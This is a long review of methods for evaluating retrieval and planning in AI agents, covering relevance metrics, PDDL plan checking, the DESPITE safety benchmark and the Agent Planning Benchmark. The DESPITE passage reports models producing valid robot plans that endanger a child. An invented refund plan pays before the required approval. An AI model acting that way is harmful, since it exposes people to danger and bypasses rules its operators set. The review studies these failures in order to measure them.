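The paper reports that learned UDCG improves on NDCG by an average of 10 points, or 36%. The reported correlations average 0.543 for NDCG and 0.643 for learned UDCG, which is a gain of 10 points but a relative gain of 18%.

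On Natural Questions, penalizing distractors accounts for only about a third of the improvement over NDCG. NDCG averages 0.52, and precision, which ignores rank, averages 0.55. Replacing yes-or-no labels with the reader's probability of answering from each relevant passage raises the average to 0.58, and penalizing distractors raises it to 0.61. The learned position weights add almost nothing, which suggests that the position effect in the controlled experiment matters little in ordinary lists.

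The test favors UDCG somewhat. Half the passage sets contained nothing relevant, and NDCG scores them all as zero, so it can't separate sets that led to wrong answers from those that led to refusals. UDCG can, because it measures the same model's tendency to decline under the same instructions.

That ability is still useful in practice. In another experiment, the researchers picked the best five of 25 passages, once by relevance labels and once by utility. Choosing by utility instead of relevance raised Llama 3.3 70B's correct answers only from 78.4% to 80.2%, but it cut wrong answers from 9.5% to 3.0%, mostly because the model declined to answer more often. A shop would much rather have its assistant decline to answer than quote an outdated policy.

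UDCG requires the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It also scores each passage alone, but Maria's refund depends on three documents together. The membership terms can't settle her request by themselves, so UDCG would count them as irrelevant and penalize them if the model tried to answer from them. Trappolini and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested questions that require combining several documents.

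### Counting facts instead of documents

CMASS scored searches by the share of the needed facts, also known as nuggets, that they found. Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, tested whether such scores predict how many of the facts reach the final text. They built 15 search set-ups from five first-stage retrieval methods, each used alone or with one of two rerankers (models that reorder the first results). They connected these set-ups to four RAG pipelines, all running on a 70B Llama model:

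- GPT-Researcher with one query, which searches once and writes a report.
- GPT-Researcher with three queries, two of which the model writes itself.
- Bullet List, which writes ten queries, extracts facts from the results and groups them.
- LangGraph, which searches, looks for gaps in what it has found, and searches again.

One task, NeuCLIR24, asks for reports on 19 topics from Chinese, Persian and Russian news. The other, RAG24, has 55 shorter questions in English. An LLM judge scored each response by the share of facts that it stated with a citation to a supporting document.

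The table compares α-nDCG, which gives less credit for repeated facts, with ordinary NDCG based on relevance labels. Each figure is the metric's Pearson correlation with the share of facts in the response. Each data point is one topic with one search set-up in the topic columns, and one set-up averaged over all topics in the set-up columns.

| Task and pipeline | α-nDCG, by topic | NDCG, by topic | α-nDCG, by set-up | NDCG, by set-up |
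|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuCLIR24, GPT-Researcher, one query | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| NeuCLIR24, GPT-Researcher, three queries | 0.35 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| NeuCLIR24, Bullet List | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| NeuCLIR24, LangGraph | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| RAG24, GPT-Researcher, one query | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| RAG24, GPT-Researcher, three queries | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
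| RAG24, Bullet List | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

When topics are compared, counting facts clearly predicts the result better for the reports, where relevance NDCG has almost no relationship with it. When set-ups are compared, which is what a developer choosing a search tool needs, this advantage mostly disappears, and relevance NDCG does as well as α-nDCG or better in five of the seven rows. The paper's claim that fact-based metrics are consistently more predictive is therefore too strong.

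The topic correlation that Samuel and colleagues report may also partly reflect differences in topic difficulty, because they pooled all the topics. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) illustrates this problem with a hypothetical metric that measures only how easy a question is. The metric would correlate with answer quality, because easy questions get better answers, but it would give every search tool the same score. Averaging over the same topics removes the problem but leaves only 15 data points. A correlation of 0.29 from 15 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7.

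On NeuCLIR24, the correlation weakens as the pipeline does more of its own searching. The retrieval metrics score only the results for the original request, but LangGraph also writes new queries based on what it finds. With LangGraph, BM25 alone (α-nDCG 0.35) and a combination of three retrievers with a reranker (0.65) both led to reports containing 49.0% of the facts. Extra searching can make up for a weak search tool, but LangGraph's best report score was still only 57%, compared with 61% for GPT-Researcher with one query.

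Bullet List on RAG24 is an exception, with a high correlation despite its ten queries. Samuel and colleagues suggest that on short questions the extra queries mostly rephrase the original one. If so, the original query's results are still a fair sample of what the pipeline will read.

They also tested ten search set-ups on WikiVideo, where a model writes articles from videos of major news events. The correlation between α-nDCG and the share of facts covered was negative, at −0.58. The researchers attribute this to the model already knowing about the events. But coverage varied only from 86.6% to 90.9% across the set-ups, so a retrieval metric had little difference to predict.

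### When recall falls and answers stay the same

Comparing a query with every document in a large collection is slow, so most dense retrieval systems use approximate nearest neighbor (ANN) search, which is faster but can miss some of the closest documents. Engineers usually tune it by recall, which here means the share of the k closest documents that the search returns.

In *ANN Search*, Dimitropoulos (2026) lowered this recall on purpose. Llama 3.1 8B answered each question from ten passages, and Dimitropoulos replaced up to six of them with the next-closest passages in the collection. Recall fell from 1.0 to 0.4, but answer quality hardly changed. On three datasets with human-written answers, an LLM judge's average grades out of 10 stayed between 9.13 and 9.19 for HotpotQA, between 8.95 and 9.01 for MS MARCO, and between 8.66 and 8.73 for PubMedQA. Results were similar on two more datasets.

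This recall measures how many of the passages closest to the query were retrieved, not how many of the relevant ones, as in BrowseComp-Plus. The replacements ranked 11th to 16th in collections of thousands of passages, so many of them were probably about as relevant as the passages they replaced. If the shop's handbook contains two copies of the refund policy, swapping one for the other lowers this recall but does no harm. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can use a faster, less exact index, but not that a search tool can miss 60% of the relevant documents without affecting the answers.

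Redundancy probably explains part of the result, since one or two of the ten passages can be enough to answer a question. Zhou (2026), in *Preference Is Not Intervention*, gave nine models eight passages per question and removed one passage at a time. Removing a passage changed the answer's score in only 13% to 37% of cases, depending on the model. Yet the eight passages together raised the average score by 0.17 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with answering without any. So the search results helped, but a single passage usually made no difference, either because it was useless or because another passage supplied the same information.

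The correlations in Schwartz and colleagues' study fit this explanation. On MS MARCO, their best retrieval metric correlated with answer quality at 0.52 to 0.60 when the list had one to two times as many documents as there were relevant ones, and at 0.26 to 0.30 when it had at least seven times as many. A long list is likely to include the needed evidence whichever retriever produced it. On scientific abstracts, which are harder to read, the correlation stayed between 0.42 and 0.49 even for the longest lists.

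The model's own knowledge is a less likely explanation, at least for MS MARCO. In *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested the same Llama model on factual questions from that dataset. It answered 19% correctly without passages, 40% with the top 20 search results and 60% with passages people had labelled relevant. On TriviaQA, it answered 76% correctly without passages and 91% with the labelled ones. Stored knowledge could therefore hide a bad search tool much more easily on TriviaQA than on MS MARCO.

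The grades are also suspect. An average near 9 out of 10 leaves little room for improvement and is hard to reconcile with the 40% accuracy that Zhang and colleagues found, though the two studies used different selections of questions and different collections. One check would be to grade answers written with no passages or with random ones. If those also scored about 9, the grades would be too insensitive to detect a bad search. Dimitropoulos didn't include this control, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the passages were redundant or the judge was lenient.

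### When a retrieval score can replace an end-to-end test

Relying on a retrieval score is most justified when choosing between search tools for a pipeline that searches once with the user's own query. In Samuel and colleagues' study, scores averaged over many questions predicted the quality of such a pipeline fairly well, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.9. Predicting whether a particular answer will be good is much harder, and none of the metrics here does it reliably.

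For an agent that writes its own queries, retrieval scores are better suited to drawing up a shortlist of search tools. Large differences in score, like the one between BM25 and the dense retriever in BrowseComp-Plus, also show up in the agent's answers, but small ones may not, so the developer should run the agent with each finalist. Before relying on a retrieval score for later decisions, it also makes sense to check on a sample of tasks, with several search tools, that higher scores go with better answers.

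For retrieval scores to predict answer quality, the labels have to mark the text that the answer needs. Brabant tested a telecom company's RAG system on 96 questions. One measure, document-level recall, gave credit for any passage from the right document, and its correlation with people's ratings of the answers was only 0.05. Word-level recall, the share of the labelled words that appeared in the retrieved passages, had a correlation of 0.35. Some of the company's documents were thousands of words long, so a passage from the right document could easily miss the answer.

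A metric fitted to one model may also be misleading for another. Zhou compared the nine models in pairs. When removing a passage changed both models' scores, the passage had helped one model and harmed the other in 33% of cases. On average, however, models scored only 0.031 higher with passages chosen based on their own results than with passages chosen for other models.

Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect with four models. Each did best with passages selected for it, second best with passages people had labelled relevant, and worst with passages selected for a different model. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 80% correctly with its own passages and 70% with the human-labelled ones. The 80% is inflated because the researchers chose those passages by checking that the model could answer correctly from each one. Still, the ranking suggests that relevance labels are a sensible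 common standard when several models will use the same search tool. UDCG can be more accurate for one model, but a shop that replaces its model has to recalculate every passage's utility, while its relevance labels stay valid until the handbook changes.

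## Plans that a program can check: block-stacking problems

Search scores depend on relevance labels, but a program can check a plan without labels if someone can write down the rules of the task. The program simulates the plan step by step and checks whether it works, whatever route it takes to the goal.

Planning researchers often use Blocksworld problems for such tests. In these problems, a robot hand rearranges towers of blocks on a table. It can hold only one block at a time and take only the top block of a tower. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) uses Blocksworld to measure how often Gemini 3 Pro, an older Google model, finds a working plan and how many unnecessary steps the plan contains.

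### How a program checks a plan

The rules are usually in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), whose original manual, *PDDL*, compares them to the "physics" of a domain. As Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) explain in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, a PDDL problem consists of two files. The domain file defines the possible facts and actions, and the task file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. Every action has preconditions, which must be true before it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The action for picking up a block from the table looks like this:

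```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (ontable ?b) (clear ?b) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?b) (not (ontable ?b))
               (not (clear ?b)) (not (handempty))))
```

For the pick-up action, the block must be on the table and clear, meaning nothing is on top of it, and the hand must be empty. Afterwards the hand holds the block, and those three conditions are no longer true. Three more actions let the hand put a held block down on the table, stack it on another block, or unstack a block from the one below it.

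Suppose block C sits on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions.

| Step | Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A, C is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds C, A is clear |
| 2 | Put C down | Hand holds C | C is on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table, B is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds B |
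| 4 | Stack B on C | Hand holds B, C is clear | B is on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table, A is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Hand holds A, B is clear | A is on B, B is on C |

Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe the standard checker in *VAL*, which has the same name as the program. Before each action, VAL compares the preconditions with the current state. If they hold, it deletes the facts that the action makes false, adds the facts that it makes true, and goes on to the next action. After the last one, it checks whether the goal holds. This procedure separates three properties:

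- A plan is executable if the preconditions of every action hold when its turn comes.
- A plan is valid if it is executable and the goal holds at the end.
- A plan is optimal if it is valid and no other valid plan costs less. In Blocksworld, the cost is the number of actions.

| Plan | Executable | Valid | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six actions above | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Move C onto B, then to the table, then continue as above (eight actions) | Yes | Yes | No |
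| Move C to the table, then put A on B (four actions) | Yes | No, because B isn't on C | No |
| Start by picking up A | No, because C is on A | No | No |

The optimality gap measures how wasteful a valid plan is:

Optimality gap = (cost of the plan − cost of the cheapest valid plan) / cost of the cheapest valid plan

For the eight-action plan, the gap is (8 − 6) / 6, or 33%. The gap is undefined for invalid plans, so a planner that solves only easy problems can have an average gap of zero. The average gap therefore means little without the share of problems solved.

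### Gemini 3 Pro and two classical planners

Calculating the gap requires the cost of the cheapest plan, which is slow to find by search when a problem has hundreds of blocks. Bohnet and colleagues avoided the search by building problems whose optimal cost follows from a formula:

Optimal cost = sum over goal blocks of 2 × (number of blocks on top) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

Each block in the way takes two actions, one to unstack it and one to put it down. Each goal block except the lowest takes two more, one to pick it up and one to stack it. In one problem, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks are on top of block 3 and three are on top of block 16, so the shortest plan takes 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions. The formula gives only even numbers, but the optimal plan lengths listed for the High Towers family are all odd, so it can't be exactly right for every family. The goal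 there may be to hold a block, which would take one extra action.

The problems fall into four families, and within each family, every problem's optimal plan is at least as long as the previous one's. High Towers always has 12 towers and one goal block, but the towers grow from about 10 blocks to almost 1,000. Harvest has one goal block in each tower, and the number of towers rises from 4 to 207. Interleaved Harvest has two goal blocks in each tower, so the planner can't deal with one tower at a time. The Grand Challenge increases the number of towers, their height and the number of goal blocks together.

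Gemini received the PDDL files and one solved example. The researchers compared it with two classical planners, programs that search through possible sequences of actions. LAMA looks for any valid plan, even a wasteful one. A\* with LM-Cut guarantees an optimal plan if it finishes. Each of the two planners had 60 seconds per problem.

| Family | Problems | Gemini, valid | Gemini, optimal | LAMA, valid | LAMA, optimal |
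|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Harvest | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Interleaved Harvest | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Grand Challenge | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 | 6 |

These counts come from the paper's problem-by-problem results. Its main text gives a success rate of about 58% for both Harvest families, but the rates calculated from these counts are 33% and 36%. Across all 174 problems, Gemini found a valid plan for 35% and LAMA for 14%. A\* with LM-Cut solved only the easiest High Towers problem, which takes five actions.

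LAMA found no plans beyond a clear limit in each family, such as 24 towers in Harvest and 20 in Interleaved Harvest. Gemini's failures were more scattered. In High Towers, it failed on a problem that needs 301 actions and then solved five harder ones, the longest with 619 actions. In the Grand Challenge, it solved the first 15 problems, which need up to 422 actions, and only one after that.

In two of the four problem families, Gemini produced valid plans that were longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues describe it as moving from perfect optimality to complete failure, with nothing in between, but that is true only of the other two families, High Towers and the Grand Challenge. In Harvest, five of Gemini's 14 valid plans were too long, and one had 456 actions where 268 would have been enough, a gap of 70%. In Interleaved Harvest, 13 of its 18 valid plans were too long, by 20% to 46%.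 LAMA's plans were usually longer than Gemini's. On the ten Interleaved Harvest problems that both solved, the average gap was 20% for Gemini and 59% for LAMA, although LAMA found the shorter plan for two.

Results on the two Harvest families show why it is worth scoring validity and optimality separately. Gemini's success rate was about the same in both, but the share of its valid plans that were optimal fell from 64% in ordinary Harvest to 28% when goal blocks shared a tower. In ordinary Harvest, clearing each goal block and then building the tower gives the shortest plan, and Gemini seems to have found this simple method.

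The experiment is weak evidence that language models plan better than classical planners. Sixty seconds is a short limit, and a general-purpose planner isn't given the simple method, which a programmer could write in a few lines. Corrêa and colleagues allowed classical planners 30 minutes on a different set of Blocksworld problems, with up to 477 blocks. LAMA solved 28 of 45 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 35. Across all eight domains they tested, with 360 problems in total, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. But in Rovers, where vehicles collect samples and images, Gemini solved 16 of 45 and LAMA solved 34. A planner's score in Blocksworld may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance on other tasks.

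Gemini may also have seen many Blocksworld problems in training. To test this, Bohnet and colleagues rewrote the problems as changes to an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or towers. Gemini solved 14 Grand Challenge problems and 14 High Towers problems in this form, almost the same numbers as before. So it didn't depend on the familiar wording, but it may still have recognized the structure. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro often still identified Blocksworld in its written reasoning.

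### Finding the first failed step

VAL rejected 15 of Gemini's plans that had exactly the optimal number of actions. It also rejected a 16-action plan for a problem that needs 1,614 actions. All of these plans fail equally under a pass-or-fail score, although some of the 15 may be long plans that are correct except for one wrong block.

The first failed step is the earliest action whose preconditions don't hold. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) explain that this step matters more than later errors because the rules don't define what happens after an illegal action, so any later errors may simply be its consequences. For example, if a plan starts by illegally picking up A, there is no sensible way to judge its second step.

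VAL can also list which facts would have to change for the failed action to work. Here, A would have to be clear. The list doesn't include an action that would clear A, but a developer can often work one out. In a formal model of the refund assistant, "pay refund" might fail because "manager approved" is false. If many plans failed for this reason, the developer would know that the planner tends to skip the approval.

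Kumar and Cohen tested whether this information can improve a planner. They had DeepSeek V3, an old model, solve 60 practice problems and located the first illegal action in each plan. For each one, they added a short example to the prompt showing which actions were legal in that situation. They then tested the model on 100 new problems. In Blocksworld with five blocks, the share of valid plans rose from 48% to 66%. (The paper calls these plans "successful" and uses "valid" for plans that are merely executable.)

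In a small grid with walls, about 2,000 characters of corrections raised the share of valid plans from 33% to 89%. When the model was instead given 20,000 characters of complete solutions to similar problems, only 9% of its plans were valid. Part of the gain in the grid may not come from correcting illegal moves, because there the researchers also corrected the first legal but wasteful move, whereas in Blocksworld they corrected only illegal ones.

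The method helped less in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a warehouse. Executable plans rose from 19% to 46%, but valid plans only from 13% to 20%. Pushing a box into a corner can make the goal impossible to reach, but the move is legal, so locating the first illegal action doesn't reveal the mistake.

Reporting executable and valid plans separately gives some of the same information for a whole test. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, compared recent models on Satellite, a domain about scheduling observations from space. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Sol each had 39% of plans valid, but 97% of GPT-6 Sol's plans were executable, compared with 74% of Claude's. GPT-6 Sol's failed plans usually followed the rules but didn't reach the goal, while about a quarter of all Claude's plans contained an illegal action.

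The prompt also made a large difference. When the prompt told models to keep track of the state, 96% of Satellite plans were executable but only 17% were valid. When the prompt gave the problem in PDDL, 65% were executable and 57% were valid, so a developer who looked only at executability would choose the prompt that produced fewer valid plans.

Across all domains, 58.3% of the invalid plans broke a rule with their very first action. Armony and colleagues see this as a sign that the models don't keep track of the state. But some of these errors may be less serious. In one example, a plan from Gemma 4 starts by picking up a block on top of another block, where the rules require "unstack". A person would understand what the model meant. The position of the first error therefore helps to find a fault but is a poor measure of how bad the plan is. The figures also leave out about a third of the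 attempts, which produced no plan that the researchers' software could read.

### Valid plans that cause harm

A robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. It can go to the table and leave the knife there, or put the knife in a drawer and close the drawer. Both plans are valid if the goal is only to put the knife down, but the first leaves the knife within the child's reach.

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models notice such dangers. Its benchmark, DESPITE, has 12,279 robot tasks, each in two PDDL versions. The model receives a basic version, which states that a child is near the table but has no rule that makes this dangerous. The checker also uses a second version with a danger counter. Putting the knife on the table raises the counter if a child is near, and a plan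 is safe only if it is valid and the counter is still zero at the end. This check happens before the robot acts, unlike a safety monitor that judges actions at run time.

The researchers calculated four scores:

- Feasibility is the share of tasks with a valid plan, whether or not it is safe.
- Safety is the share of tasks with a valid plan that triggers no danger.
- Safety precision is safety divided by feasibility, or the share of valid plans that are safe.
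- Safety intention is the share of plans that trigger no danger when the checker ignores failed preconditions and carries on. It is meant to show whether a model avoids danger even when its plan wouldn't work.

They tested 23 models, all now old, on 1,044 tasks that a panel of seven models had found difficult. The table shows six of the 23 models.

| Model | Feasibility | Safety intention |
|---|---|---|
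| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, without reasoning | 51.5% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5% | 41.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a valid plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. Five models had feasibility above 90%, so a validity score would rank them as nearly equal, but their safety precision ranged from 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 81.4% for GPT-5.

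Among the 18 open models, feasibility rose by 26.8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, while safety intention rose by only 4.5. Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked. Reasoning also nearly doubled DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's feasibility but added only about 10 points to its safety intention.

Safety intention is hard to interpret for weak models, because an empty plan never triggers a danger and would therefore count as safe. Part of Llama 3.2 3B's 41.4% may come from plans that never reach the dangerous action. However, when the researchers inspected 50 plans by hand, they agreed with the score every time. The problem hardly arises for the strongest models, since almost all their plans work.

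The researchers chose difficult tasks, so the 28% isn't an estimate of how often robots would cause harm in practice. Even on a sample of the easier tasks, Kimi-K2-Instruct produced a plan that was both valid and safe only 60% of the time.

DESPITE also shows that the optimality gap can penalize safe plans. In the simplified example, leaving the knife on the table takes two actions and putting it in the drawer takes four. If the formal model leaves out the danger, the safe plan has an optimality gap of 100%. In a typical DESPITE task, the safe plan is one action longer than the dangerous one. An evaluator who rewards short plans should first make sure that the rules or the goal include the necessary precautions.

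### When the formal model is wrong or missing

The checker gives the same verdict on a plan every time, but that verdict can be wrong if the formal model is wrong. In one task from the DESPITE benchmark, a robot has to clean a television. The benchmark marks pouring cleaning solution onto a cloth as dangerous, because the cloth may drip, and spraying the screen directly as safe. The usual advice for televisions is the opposite. A language model wrote the tasks and their danger conditions. Human reviewers rejected about a third of the tasks that had passed the automatic checks, but they evidently let some debatable ones through.

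A formal model can also reject plans that work. In *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*, Lin, Grastien and Bercher start with plans that people know to be valid but the model rejects, and repair the model so that it accepts them. Running a few known good and bad plans through the checker before scoring an agent is an easy way to find errors in the model.

Writing a formal model for office work is possible but laborious. Kang (2025) wrote one for simple business workflows in *Scaling LLM Planning*. A program generated 2,296 problems that require the planner to call tools in the right order and ask the user for missing information. On the solvable problems, 91% of Llama 3.1 405B's plans were executable, 85% were valid and 69% were optimal. VAL couldn't handle the PDDL features these problems needed, so Kang checked the plans with a planner instead. The model's rules are much simpler than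 those of a real office. A tool can run as soon as its inputs are known, and the checker doesn't test whether using it is a good idea.

Kang notes that real business systems can involve thousands of software interfaces, and somebody would have to describe the preconditions and effects of each one. Some goals are also hard to formalize. Howey and colleagues mention goals that are political, ambiguous or likely to change.

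For the refund assistant, the shop could easily write its time limits and approval rule in PDDL, but a rule that replies should be helpful and polite has no obvious PDDL version. If the shop left out the approval rule, the checker would accept a plan that pays Maria straight away, and would score it higher for being shorter. Most office and web tasks have no formal model, so their plans need another kind of reference, such as the one in the Agent Planning Benchmark.

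## Plans that no program can fully check: the Agent Planning Benchmark

In one request that has no formal model, a customer at a beach restaurant sends an agent photos of the table and the menu. The agent has to identify the drinks, look for discounts, add a 10% service charge and 7% sales tax, split the bill between three people, find out where the beer comes from and produce a receipt.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses requests like this one to test how well models plan. It pairs each request with one worked plan that solves it, and an LLM judge uses that plan as a reference when grading other plans.

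### Tasks and reference plans

The Agent Planning Benchmark (APB) has 4,209 cases in five settings.

| Setting | Cases | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic planning | 1,109 | Write the complete plan, with every tool call, before anything runs |
| Step-wise planning | 900 | Read part of a run, including tool results, and choose the next one to three actions |
| Extraneous tools | 1,500 | Plan with 2 to 10 extra tools that look relevant but don't help |
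| Broken tool | 300 | Carry on after a tool returns an error, with a replacement available |
| Unsolvable tasks | 400 | Recognize that no valid plan exists, and refuse |

The requests come from five existing datasets and from real traffic on an online agent platform. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make most of the dataset requests harder by rewriting them and adding tools. For example, the restaurant request was originally a five-step question about the price of the beer, and the new version takes eleven steps. Claude also simulated a full run of each new request, including the tools' results, and then condensed the runs into reference plans, each with a list of tool calls. The researchers describe a reference plan as one workable solution, not necessarily the only one or the most efficient.

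The 1,109 base cases for holistic planning went through three kinds of check:

1. A program rejected records with missing fields or with calls to tools that weren't on the list.
2. Language models judged whether the request and the tools were realistic, then looked for errors in the run.
3. Two of the paper's authors independently reviewed every case, and a third settled disagreements. If a case needed correcting, an author who hadn't made the correction checked it again.

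This is a careful process, but the reviewers read the plans without running them. Because Claude made up the tool results for the rewritten requests, we don't know whether those reference plans would work with real tools.

### Six types of error

The judge decides whether each plan is correct and lists its errors, which fall into six types. The refund examples here are invented.

| Type | Meaning | Example in a plan for Maria's refund |
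|---|---|---|
| E1: goal understanding | The plan pursues the wrong goal | It arranges a repair |
| E2: incomplete task | The plan leaves out part of the request, or stops too early | It gets approval but never pays |
| E3: constraint violation | The plan breaks an explicit instruction | It pays $240 without a manager's approval |
| E4: logic error | A step needs something that no earlier step provides | It calculates the refund before looking up the price |
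| E5: tool use | The plan misunderstands what a tool does or what input it needs | It searches the handbook for Maria's purchase |
| E6: hallucination | The plan relies on a tool or fact that doesn't exist | It calls an "instant refund" tool that the shop doesn't have |

The judge also grades each plan from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. A complete plan that is on the right track but lacks one key component gets 0.6.

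Sun and colleagues tested 12 models, all now old. The table shows five of them. Each error column gives the share of complete plans with that type of error.

| Model | Complete plans correct | Average grade | Constraint violations | Logic errors | Next steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 0.91 | 16.4% | 6.3% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 0.89 | 16.7% | 6.9% | 80.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 0.86 | 24.4% | 11.4% | 77.3% |
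| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 0.62 | 43.7% | 36.4% | 57.6% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 8.4% | 0.49 | 49.7% | 45.1% | 38.8% |

When models wrote complete plans, constraint violations were the most common error for 11 of the 12 models. When they chose only the next steps, logic errors were the most common for all 12. A developer who sees many constraint violations might start by checking how the prompt presents the rules.

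The average grade can make a weak planner look useful. InternVL3.5-30B has an average grade of 0.49, but fewer than one in ten of its complete plans would work, so the share of correct plans matters more.

Extra tools lowered GPT-5's share of correct complete plans from 77.3% to 55.4%. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, because Sun and colleagues told the judge to fail any plan that used one of the extra tools, even for a single harmless look-up.

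On the unsolvable tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72% of requests with contradictory constraints, but only 16% of those that needed a missing tool and 19% of those that depended on information it couldn't have, such as the name of a restaurant "we discussed in the morning meeting". These rates may understate how well the models can recognize unsolvable tasks. The benchmark's usual prompt for complete plans states that the request is solvable, and if the models saw that prompt here too, they had a reason not to refuse.

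### A sound plan that doesn't match the reference

Matching a plan against a reference is cheaper than using a judge. Suppose the shop's reference plan for Maria is to look up her purchase, look up her membership, request approval and pay the refund. Three planners propose something else:

- Plan A looks up the membership first and the purchase second, then continues like the reference.
- Plan B opens Maria's customer profile, which shows both her purchases and her membership, then requests approval and pays.
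- Plan C does both look-ups, pays, and requests approval afterwards.

Plans A and B are sound, but C breaks the shop's rule. The simplest method compares the tools in the plan with those in the reference and combines precision and recall into an F1 score. Plan B uses three tools, two of which are among the reference's four, so its precision is 2/3, its recall is 2/4 and its F1 is 0.57.

A stricter method compares the order of steps. It can require the exact sequence or only the dependencies, which are pairs of steps where one must come before the other. The reference has three dependencies: each look-up comes before the approval, and the approval comes before the payment.

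The shop can also write its rules as constraints. For example, the agent must know the purchase date and membership status before it pays a refund, and a refund above $200 needs approval first.

| Plan | Tool match (F1) | Exact sequence | Dependencies kept | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sound) | 1.00 | No match | 3 of 3 | Pass |
| B (sound) | 0.57 | No match | 1 of 3 | Pass |
| C (pays too early) | 1.00 | No match | 2 of 3 | Fail |

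Matching tools gives C a perfect score and B the lowest. Matching dependencies still puts C ahead of B, because B lacks two look-up steps that are in the reference. Only the constraints separate the sound plans from the bad one. Checking them doesn't require a full formal model, but somebody has to record that the profile shows the membership status.

An LLM judge can recognize that the profile replaces both look-ups. Sun and colleagues identified 267 correct plans by hand, and 54 of them (20%) took a different route from the reference. Their judge, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with people on 92.6% of these 54, compared with 98.1% of the plans that followed the reference. So the reference still influences the judge slightly, but much less than it would a matching program.

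LLM judges can also be too lenient. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier benchmark of recorded runs, AgentRewardBench, in which LLM judges often overestimated agents' success, while rule-based checks underestimated it.

### Grading a plan without seeing the run

Suppose a plan skips the approval, but Maria's manager happens to have approved the refund by phone. A judge who sees the successful payment may overlook the missing step. The plan's score then partly reflects whether the task succeeded, so its correlation with the end-to-end score would be poor evidence that good planning leads to success.

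For this reason, *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge only the goal, the available tools and the initial plan. The prompt also forbids the judge to use actions, tool outputs, errors, later revisions or the final answer. The judge, always a different model from the planner, scores the plan from 0 to 3 based on whether it covers the goal, uses suitable tools with the right inputs, orders the steps sensibly and avoids unnecessary work. Jia and colleagues, whose framework inspired this rubric, have their judge extract the plan from the record of the run, which makes hindsight harder to rule out.

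Plan adherence measures how closely the agent's actions follow its stated plan, so the judge needs a record of the run. Oota and colleagues use a separate prompt that instructs the judge to ignore the plan's quality and whether the task succeeded. If the agent explicitly revises its plan during the run, the judge compares the agent's actions with the revised plan.

### Quality, adherence and success

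Oota and colleagues tested four ways of planning, each with its own control program. A predefined plan stays fixed. A sequential planner revises the remaining steps as results come in. A hierarchical planner divides the task into subgoals with their own steps. A search planner writes up to four alternative plans and tries each from a fresh start, and a judge then chooses the best run. The table shows results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. Adherence is the share of planned steps that the agent completed.

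| Planning method | Plan quality (0–3) | Adherence | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predefined | 2.75 | 87.1% | 55.6% |
| Sequential | 2.84 | 100% | 63.3% |
| Hierarchical | 2.72 | 81.2% | 84.0% |
| Search | 2.53 | 99.6% | 91.8% |

The method with the lowest plan quality completed the most tasks. Within each method, plan quality hardly predicted which tasks would succeed, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.18 across the two models and two random seeds tested. How the agent carried out its plan mattered more. A generic agent given plans of the same average quality as the sequential plans (2.84) completed only 48% of the tasks.

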